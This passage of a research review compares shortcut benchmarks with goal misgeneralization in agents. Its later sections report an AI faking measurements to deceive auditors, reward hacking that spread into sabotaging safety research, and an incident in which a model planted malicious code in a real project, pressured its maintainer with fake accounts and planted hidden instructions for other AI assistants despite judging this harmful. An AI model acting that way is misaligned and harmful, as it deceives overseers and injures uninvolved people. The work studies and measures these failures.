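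Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with plain black backgrounds, where a red line appears only in the red grid and a green line only in the green one. An agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, leaving 44% unexplained. Agents trained to reach a red line on black had only one grid to learn from, yet about half of them pursued a red gem and half a yellow line, and the researchers don't know why. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ten runs, the number used in the study of classifiers, would probably miss behaviour this rare.

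Brown and Young found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing agents more than colour. Their fitted model gives crosses a strength of 8.9, rings and pluses 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Colour can still outweigh shape, since red and blue are both stronger than diamonds. In the model, shape accounts for about two thirds of the goal's value for an agent trained on a red cross, while colour accounts for 56% for an agent trained on a red diamond. Consistent with this, the actual agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, and the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects.

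| Study | System | What it saw | Cue it usually followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | Classifiers | Coloured figures in varying positions | Colour |
| Langosco and colleagues | Agent | Objects of a few pixels, sometimes invisible | Colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Agents | Clear objects; yellow overlaps with red and green | Colour, but it varied with the test colour and the seed |
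| Brown and Young | Agents | Clear objects; red, blue and green don't overlap | Shape, except for weak shapes |

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, which some earlier studies found to favour shape over colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two groups' agents and one of the classifiers were convolutional too. The difference between classifiers and agents can't explain it either, because preferences also differ among the agents.

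A more likely reason is how easy each cue was to use. When Scimeca and colleagues measured the complexity of shape, the network had to recognize a figure at many sizes, angles and positions. Brown and Young drew each object inside a maze cell of 16 by 16 pixels, so a network could recognize a cross from a nearly fixed pattern. Their black objects had the same colour as the maze walls, which made black a poor guide to the goal. The studies also measured preference differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested particular pairs of objects, whereas Brown and Young averaged over many pairs. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in both classifiers and agents, so the explanation is a conjecture.

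Classifiers don't all follow the same cue either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much performance suffered. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images relied most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more heavily on texture. A rule that "networks prefer colour" would therefore fail for many classifiers, even before anyone applied it to an agent. Simplicity may better predict which cue a network follows, but a forecaster would have to measure how simple each cue is for the particular network and images.

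### What a single-stage image dataset can represent

An ordinary image dataset can reproduce the ambiguity between a yellow gem and a red line. Researchers could label frames from the maze by the position of the yellow line, train the agent's network on them, and check whether the network locates the gem or the red line when both appear. If the network made the same choices as the agents, image processing would be enough to explain the agents' preference. A dataset can also vary the share of counterexamples, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

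A standard shortcut benchmark can't represent the order of training, because all its examples belong to one stage. Researchers could add a second stage by training a classifier on one set of labels and then on another, and test whether an early cue blocks a later one, as Brown and Young found. Standard comparisons on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds don't do this. A network pretrained on ImageNet retains preferences from that training, but the benchmark's score doesn't separate their effect from that of the new data.

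Exploration is harder to add, because a classifier's answers don't affect which photographs it sees. The agent that followed its partner had little need to explore while the partner was right, and it didn't start exploring when the penalties began. Keys and chests have no direct counterpart either, because naming one photograph correctly doesn't enable a classifier to name the next.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent remains competent when it fails, so it couldn't distinguish failures like those of the CoinRun and Pong agents. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies on its way to the wrong place, while the Pong agent could no longer play once its opponent was hidden.

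## Shortcut methods tried on agents and oversight tasks

Image benchmarks leave out much of how agents acquire their goals, but remedies developed on them might still work on agents. Few researchers have tested this directly by applying such a remedy to an agent and measuring which goal it pursues. The most relevant attempt used ACE on CoinRun.

### ACE in CoinRun

On image datasets, ACE trains two classifiers that fit the labelled data but confidently disagree on some of the unlabelled data. Armstrong and colleagues turned CoinRun into a similar problem by classifying moments of play instead of photographs:

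1. Train an agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and collect situations that earned a reward and situations that did not. Each example contains two consecutive frames, which show how the agent is moving, and a grey bar whose shade encodes its action.
2. Explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right, and save the first 50 time steps of each. The agent gets no rewards here.
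3. Use ACE to find two estimates of the reward function that fit the labelled examples but differ on the new ones. One of them favoured reaching the right-hand end and the other favoured reaching the coin.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image from each estimate and ask which one shows success.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen estimate as its reward.

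A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two estimates. The table shows how often each agent got the coin when the coin was placed at random. The baseline agent moves and jumps to the right at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% | 9.92 |
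| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues get their more than four-fold improvement by comparing the margins in the last column. The coin rate itself rose by about a fifth, and the share of levels in which the agent missed the coin fell from 41% to 28%. Subtracting a baseline makes sense because an agent that ignores the coin still touches it often, but the ratio depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the standard agent's small lead over the baseline comes only from better dodging, a baseline with the same skills would also score about 59%. The standard agent's margin would then be close to zero, and the ratio would mean little.

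The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal changed. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the coin was close to monsters. The standard agent stayed away, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could catch it. Better dodging would not explain either case, although these are only two levels that the researchers picked.

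Kahn (2023) writes in *Fortune* that ACE tests which of its two hypotheses best explains the new data. But in the experiment, a person chose between the hypotheses, because the new levels contained no rewards and so could not favour either one. Without that choice, the prudent version of ACE achieved about 60% of the full margin. Armstrong and colleagues expect that agents will eventually be able to choose for themselves.

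### Controls that the CoinRun test lacked

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had practised on levels like those in the test. This extra practice was only 0.05% of the 200 million steps in the original training, but it could still have taught the agent to handle situations that arise only when the coin is away from the right-hand end. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice while rewarding it for reaching the right-hand end. If its coin rate stayed near 59%, practice alone could not explain ACE's gain.

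A second control would replace ACE in step 3 with ordinary training (ERM) of a single classifier on the labelled moments. That classifier might learn to recognize the wall, the coin or a mixture of the two. If it learned the coin, the agent would improve without ACE. Armstrong and colleagues did not try DivDis or D-BAT either, so the experiment can't show whether the best method on images is also best for this agent. Benoit and colleagues found that both methods depend heavily on the choice of network, and ACE's result could too.

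With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error in each coin rate is only about 0.2 percentage points. But Armstrong and colleagues give one rate per agent and don't report how much it varies between training runs. Their rates also can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

Aligned AI, which developed ACE, had a commercial interest in the result. Kahn reports that the company had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. ACE was proprietary at the time, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test. Daniels, Armstrong and others published a version of the algorithm in 2025, but tested it on other tasks. No other group appears to have published a replication on CoinRun.

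The procedure also suits CoinRun unusually well, because two frames are enough to show whether the agent has reached the coin or the wall. It would not have helped the agent that cut down every tree, because the two goals there differed only in their long-term effects. In the game with keys and chests, picking up a key earned no reward in training, so neither reward estimate would have been likely to favour keys.

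### Detecting tampered measurements

Developers also want to know when an AI system has only made its results look good. For example, a coding model might alter the tests so that its code passes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for detecting this kind of deception.

Each example in the dataset "Diamond in a Vault" is a short Python program. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" run code that can change the list. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine among the vault's objects, the greatest hardness among them, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one case, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness test, and altered code fakes the other two results. Roger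 and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

In the trusted part of the training data, the measurements always match the truth, so "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are completely correlated. The untrusted part contains more complicated programs and has 20,000 examples. Of these, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, but the detector gets no labels distinguishing the two. Detectors are scored by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one.

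"Generated Stories" replaces the programs with stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a forged website. GPT-4 also judges what each check would find and whether the AI would really reach the target.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on these two datasets, treating the measurements as the shortcut and the real outcome as the intended feature. They compared both methods with two simple baselines and with probing for evidence of tampering, the best method from Roger and colleagues. That method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to recognize when the measurements contradict each other, which may be a sign of a failed attempt at tampering.

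ACE had less information because it wasn't given the measurements for the untrusted examples. The best method's AUROC was 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 1% of that on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories it did worse than the best method but much better than the simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. The scores are averages over eight random seeds.

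This suggests that ACE could be useful against a system skilled enough to leave no contradictory measurements, since the best method depends on such contradictions. However, Daniels and colleagues gave ACE other helpful information. They set its lower bound on the mix rate to 0.1, close to the actual share of fake positives among the untrusted examples (about 10%). In deployment, a developer might not know how common tampering was. They also used the fact that the measurements are never negative when the outcome is good. ACE therefore only had to look for disagreements in one direction, and the researchers knew to keep the classifier that outputs "no" when the two disagree.

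Daniels and colleagues also warn that the untrusted examples are harder whether or not there is tampering. The two classifiers could therefore disagree because a program is complicated, even if the diamond is safe. The best method scored 0.86 on Generated Stories in the original study but 0.961 in the new one. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in random initialization and data order caused the gap, and they advise against comparing scores between the two studies.

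Roger and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on last-layer retraining, the idea behind DFR, and trained it only on the trusted examples. On Generated Stories it scored well below 0.5, so it usually ranked fake positives above real ones. DFR normally retrains on a set that includes counterexamples, and the trusted set has none. The result shows what can happen when a developer lacks the examples that DFR's success on Waterbirds depends on, but it is not a fair test of DFR at its best.

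All of these experiments involve classifying fixed texts. No AI system was trying to evade the detectors, which Roger and colleagues list as a limitation. They consider Diamond in a Vault the least realistic of their four datasets. The dataset closest to a problem developers will soon face involves judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct. None of their methods clearly beat the simple baselines on that dataset, and Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE on it.

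### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a different approach to goal misgeneralization in agents. They changed which levels the agent trains on, using a quantity called regret:

regret of a policy in a level = best possible return in that level − the policy's return there

Ordinary training maximizes the average return. Minimax regret looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mixture of levels that is worst for it:

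minimize over policies π: the maximum over mixtures of levels Λ of the average regret of π on Λ

Suppose an agent earns a return of 1 in the 99 out of 100 levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and 0 in the one level where they conflict. Its average return is 0.99, so ordinary training has little left to correct. But its worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible, because an adversary can choose the conflicting level every time.

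They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however rare the conflicting levels were in training. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose from all the levels that might occur in deployment, and that the reward is correct in the levels it chooses.

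Training can only approximate this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing algorithms that store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. One of them, ACCEL, also makes new levels by editing stored ones. Regret is usually estimated as the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the agent's current average. For comparison, they also tried an "oracle" that calculates the best possible return exactly.

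The algorithms were tested in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, it had to reach cheese that was usually on a dish, and in the third, it had to collect keys to open chests. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the wrong goal until conflicting levels made up about 10% of training in the first and third worlds, and about 1% in the second. In the first world, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of training levels were conflicting. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

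The other methods fell short of the ideal when conflicting levels were extremely rare or absent. When they were extremely rare, an algorithm that can only replay levels it has already encountered seldom found any. When there were none, as in the original CoinRun levels, even ACCEL needed edits that could create such levels.

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with the usual regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. The conflicting levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return in them by chance. The method estimates the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. If the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests, its estimated regret for opening one is zero, so the adversary does not prioritize the level.

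### Why a shared objective is not transfer

Like group DRO, minimax regret trains against the worst case. Group DRO minimizes the highest loss over labelled groups, while minimax regret uses an adversary to search for the levels with the highest regret. This requires no labels for the proxy goal, but it requires a simulator or another source of levels.

Measuring return against the best possible return also matters. If walls completely surround the cheese in one level, every policy gets a return of zero there, so an objective based only on the lowest return can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Regret in that level is also zero for every policy, so the adversary chooses levels where the agent could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case return can still produce goal misgeneralization when the highest achievable return is low in some levels.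 Copying group DRO's objective directly, with low return in place of high loss, would have this problem.

The success of minimax regret is not evidence that group DRO's results on Waterbirds transfer to agents. Researchers originally developed regret-based training for reinforcement learning, to make agents learn faster and cope with difficult levels. The theorem follows from the definition of regret and holds regardless of how group DRO performs on image benchmarks. ACCEL also has no worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to compare with its results in the grid worlds, because it works by editing levels and Waterbirds has none.

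### Invariance and robustness methods on agents

IRM is more directly connected to the benchmarks, since its best-known success was on Colored MNIST. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapted a variant of IRM to reinforcement learning. Each training domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Training updates each policy in turn to improve the return in its own domain.

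In one experiment, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The training levels had red or green keys, and the test levels had grey ones. The new method earned an average reward of 0.85 with grey keys, compared with 0.80 for PPO, the standard algorithm, but PPO's results varied so much across the ten training runs that the gap could be due to chance. In another experiment, a simulated robot opened doors whose hinges had much more friction than in training. The new method succeeded 2 to 4 percentage points more often, again with large variation between runs.

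The gain was clearer in a simple control problem where the agent received 1,000 distracting readings that changed between domains. With five training domains, the new method reduced the cost from 78.6 to 52.3, compared with 32.1 for a policy with full information.

None of these tests gave the agent a proxy goal. An agent that can't use a key because it is grey has failed at the task and is not competently pursuing another goal. Door friction isn't a shortcut. The results therefore show that a relative of IRM can improve generalization in agents, which is useful but is a different problem from goal misgeneralization.

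Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, added the IRM penalty to four existing methods for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert and receives no rewards. On four control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, the penalty generally didn't improve performance, and it made training less stable.

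Bica and colleagues' other test closely resembled Colored MNIST, with a shortcut that reversed at test time. The agent had to imitate doctors' decisions to put intensive care patients on a ventilator. They added variables to the patients' records that matched the doctor's decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test environment. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with the doctors in the test environment.

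| Imitation method | Without IRM | With IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| RCAL | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| ValueDICE | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| EDM | 78.6 | 78.1 |

The penalty helped one method slightly and lowered the average by 0.7 points. There was less to repair than in Colored MNIST, because an agent that relied entirely on the planted variables would have agreed with the doctors at most about 20% of the time. Improvement was still possible, since Bica and colleagues' own method reached 85.5%. They had an interest in showing that IRM alone was not enough and may have tuned it less carefully than their own method. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes applying the penalty instead to the network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

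*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies a method related to group DRO to language models. The method trains for robustness to data shifts, both when learning a reward model from human preferences and when tuning a language model with that reward. It improved scores on a reward-model benchmark at some settings. The paper also reports a single run testing the reward models on reasoning tasks, which measured how well they judged answers, not which goal an agent pursued.

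### How many comparisons this gives

The table lists the tests in which researchers applied a shortcut method, or a closely related one, to an agent or an oversight task. The source column gives a benchmark on which the original method did well.

| Method | Source benchmark | Target task | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Six completely correlated datasets | CoinRun | Coin rate rose from 59.1% to 71.7% | Armstrong and colleagues, its developers |
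| ACE | Same six datasets | Tampering detection, two datasets | Beat simple baselines; below the best specialized method | Daniels and colleagues, its developers |
| DivDis | Same six datasets | Same two datasets | Beat simple baselines; below ACE | Daniels and colleagues, developers of a rival |
| Probe modelled on DFR | Waterbirds | Tampering detection, stories | Below chance | Roger and colleagues, who did not develop DFR |
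| Variant of IRM | Colored MNIST | Coloured keys, doors, control with distractors | Small gains on the first two; large gain on the third | Sonar and colleagues, its developers |
| IRM penalty | Colored MNIST | Imitation learning, five tasks | No general gain | Bica and colleagues, developers of a rival |
| Relative of group DRO | Waterbirds | Reward models and language-model tuning | Gains at some settings | *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, which proposes it |

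Only the CoinRun test measured whether a method from the shortcut benchmarks stopped an agent from pursuing a proxy goal. It compared only ACE and standard training. Estimating a correlation between benchmark performance and goal misgeneralization would take many more methods, because any two points lie on a straight line. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would need about 16 methods to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Combining the rows of the table would not help, because they report different outcomes on different scales.

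ACE beat DivDis on tampering detection, as it had on the benchmarks at a mix rate of 0.1, which is close to the share of fake positives in the tampering data. In a single comparison of two methods, the order would match half the time by chance.

IRM's null result in imitation learning can count for or against the benchmarks, depending on which Colored MNIST result is used. IRM's original lead over ERM would have predicted the null result poorly, but the near-tie that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found without labelled test images would have predicted it well.

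## Planted shortcuts and unplanned failures in language agents

Many agents are now language models that search the web, run code and work on one task for hours. A shortcut for such an agent can be a phrase in the prompt, and it can trigger an action as well as an answer. Researchers have planted such shortcuts to see when agents learn them. Developers and a government institute have also investigated serious unplanned failures, some of which affected real people and companies.

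### A tag that triggers web searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, for which a web search helps, and half were maths problems, for which the model could run Python code. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it had used. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant piece of text to every factual question but not to the maths problems. The text was a made-up web-index tag, the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to mark the final answer in a certain format.

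They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the added text. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the agent searched the web. The school-level problems come from a dataset not used in training.

| Added text | Advanced problems, without text | Advanced problems, with text | School-level problems, without text | School-level problems, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
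| REFERENCE | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Answer format | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. For agents trained without the text, adding it to the test problems raised searches by at most 1.8 points, so the habit came from the pairing in training.

Most of the needless searches did little harm. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of the school-level problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, against 84.4% without the tag. A benchmark that scored only final answers would have barely detected the shortcut. Because accuracy stayed high, this is also not goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, which requires a low reward in the new setting.

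The shortcut also persisted despite many counterexamples. Yang and colleagues weakened the correlation by adding the answer-format instruction to some maths problems too. When all the training questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction raised searches on advanced maths problems by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% were factual and 11.7 at 80%, but zero at 70% and about two points or less at 60% and 50%. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour considerably. One likely reason is that the CoinRun agent lost its reward if it missed the coin, whereas a needless search didn't reduce this agent's reward as long as the answer was right. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the sudden drop between 80% and 70% may be partly due to chance.

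The reverse experiment gave a different result. The researchers added code-like text, such as the first line of a Python script, to the maths problems and tested the agent on factual questions. The text raised Python use by at most 5.2 points, about as much as it did for agents trained without it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent having learned to use search well without making similar progress with code. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

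But the code-like text might also have been a weaker cue. To check, the researchers swapped the two, putting the code-like text in factual questions and the search-like text in maths problems. The table gives the largest increase in needless use of each tool, in percentage points.

| Tool paired with the text in training | Text suggests that tool | Text suggests the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Search, which the agent learned to use well | 39.2 | 3.5 |
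| Python, which it did not | 5.2 | 2.2 |

Both competence and the meaning of the text seem to matter. The code-like text marked factual questions just as reliably as the search-like text had, yet the agent mostly ignored it. Scimeca and colleagues could use the simplicity of each cue to explain which one an image classifier followed. Here the cues were similarly simple, and the difference probably came from what the model already associated with them. A researcher would need to know those associations to predict which shortcut a language agent will learn, and couldn't get them from a dataset of coloured shapes.

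The role of competence is less certain, because the comparison covers only two tools, and they differ in other ways too. Before training, the model answered about 58% of the advanced maths problems but only about 25% of the factual questions. A cue may therefore attach to whatever behaviour training is currently strengthening, whether or not the agent is good at it. Testing an agent that was already an expert searcher before training would distinguish the two explanations.

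To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call, so a correct answer after one unnecessary search earned 0.5 instead of 1. With this penalty, the added text raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems stayed about the same or improved.

Unlike group DRO, this remedy doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. But the judge has to identify correctly when a search is necessary, which amounts to having labels for the intended feature. The published results for these agents also cover only maths problems, on which never searching is a good policy, so they don't show whether the agents still searched when they needed a fact. The researchers tried no methods from the image benchmarks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the methods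 that did best on Waterbirds would have worked here.

### Planted patterns in fine-tuning data

Shuieh and colleagues compared three standard ways of fine-tuning a language model, none of which was a remedy for shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

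The researchers built nine training sets, each with a planted pattern. In one, only the good answers contained a date. In another, all the correct answers to maths problems were between 1 and 5. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The researchers fine-tuned a total of 162 models from three Llama models of different sizes. The table shows their percentage accuracy on ordinary questions, averaged over the three sizes. Each cell lists the result for the 10% training sets first, then the 90% sets.

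| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: answer from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths: certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a text: certain common words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text: answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
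| Questions on a text: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two writing tasks, SFT scored zero, KTO less than 1% and DPO at most 13.3%, so those tasks provide little evidence about shortcuts.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust on maths, while SFT does better on questions about a text. However, most of these differences already existed when the pattern was rare. On maths, DPO and KTO scored more than 20 points higher than SFT with the pattern at only 10%, which suggests that they better preserved the models' mathematical ability, regardless of their effect on shortcut use.

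The change from 10% to 90% is a better measure of resistance to the pattern. By that measure DPO was the most stable, since its accuracy never moved by more than three points on the tasks in the table. The change in SFT's accuracy ranged from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 35.7. But SFT went through the data three times and DPO only once, and SFT's learning rate was almost seven times higher. DPO's stability may come from these settings, because a model that changes less in training has less opportunity to learn a shortcut.

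Shuieh and colleagues also can't show that a model followed the pattern, because they measured only overall accuracy. A model that put an unnecessary date in every answer could still have scored well. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, added and removed a tag while keeping the question the same.

### A model built to generalize badly

In both of those studies, researchers planted a pattern in the data and tested whether the model learned it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead planted two complete ways of behaving in the model, then used reinforcement learning to select one.

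They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions. They then fine-tuned a small language model on two kinds of transcript. One kind begins with "I am Alice" and contains a correct answer under label A and a refusal under label B. The other begins with "I am Bob" and contains a refusal under label A and a correct answer under label B. After this stage, the model began with "I am Alice" about half the time and "I am Bob" the other half, under either label.

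Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to begin as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 it had scored before any of this training. Under label B, its accuracy on the same questions fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on label B had the reverse effect. These results are averages over five training runs.

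A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies πᵢ with weights wᵢ, and each policy earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions. The mixture's average reward is

J = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ

If each weight depends on an adjustable score, with a higher score giving a higher weight, then training by gradient ascent changes policy i's score at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − J)

so policies that earn more than the average gain weight and the others lose it. If Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns nothing and each has a weight of 0.5, then J is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy below the best eventually approaches zero. The calculation uses only rewards earned in training, so what Alice does under label B never enters it.

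The effect also appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of exam questions replaced the labels. Another version used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model was about 60% accurate under those labels and 0% accurate under the rest.

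They also used years as labels, to imitate a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026 improved the model on each year in turn, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The researchers had built in this last result, since none of the model's three policies ever answered a question labelled 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues say they don't expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. They offer the examples as proof that a model can succeed in training and still fail systematically elsewhere, and as test cases for methods meant to detect or prevent such failures. Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the examples don't show how likely these failures are.

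The demonstration shows that a model can fail in a new setting even though it has every ability the setting requires. But refusing to answer is hardly the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A policy that competently did something else under label B would be a closer match to goal misgeneralization.

### Cheating in production training environments

Evidence about likelihood has to come from models trained much like real products. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production.

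The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The original fault was in the reward, which favoured cheating. No reward favoured sabotage, so the spread from cheating to sabotage was a failure of generalization. This distinction is supported by what happened when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable: it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The same kind of cheating generalized differently depending on how the prompt described it. Shortcut benchmarks have no counterpart to this remedy, because a bird classifier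 does not represent whether using the background is permitted.

The experiment used real environments, but it was only partly natural because the researchers had deliberately supplied the knowledge of how to cheat. They set out to study reward hacking and its consequences, and the result did not confirm a forecast from any shortcut benchmark.

### Attacks on real people and companies

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that models had acted against people uninvolved in its tests. The institute had given the models capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of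 43 runs, the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

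Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might simply have made a mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the point just before the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its transcript with a summary, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with software that imitated the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

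After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. Yet it went ahead with the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six comparison models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

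A text dataset that asked whether a target was legitimate would have missed this gap between answers and actions, because it would have measured only the answers. With enough evidence in the prompt, Mythos 5 would have done well on it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a similar gap between a model's behavior in conversations and its behavior as an agent. Both results suggest that a model's good performance on questions is weak evidence about what it will do in the middle of a long task.

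Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated and that the researchers judged clearly invalid. For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, but a human maintainer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

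To find out how common the behaviour was, they wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model was stuck on an exercise and could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
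| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

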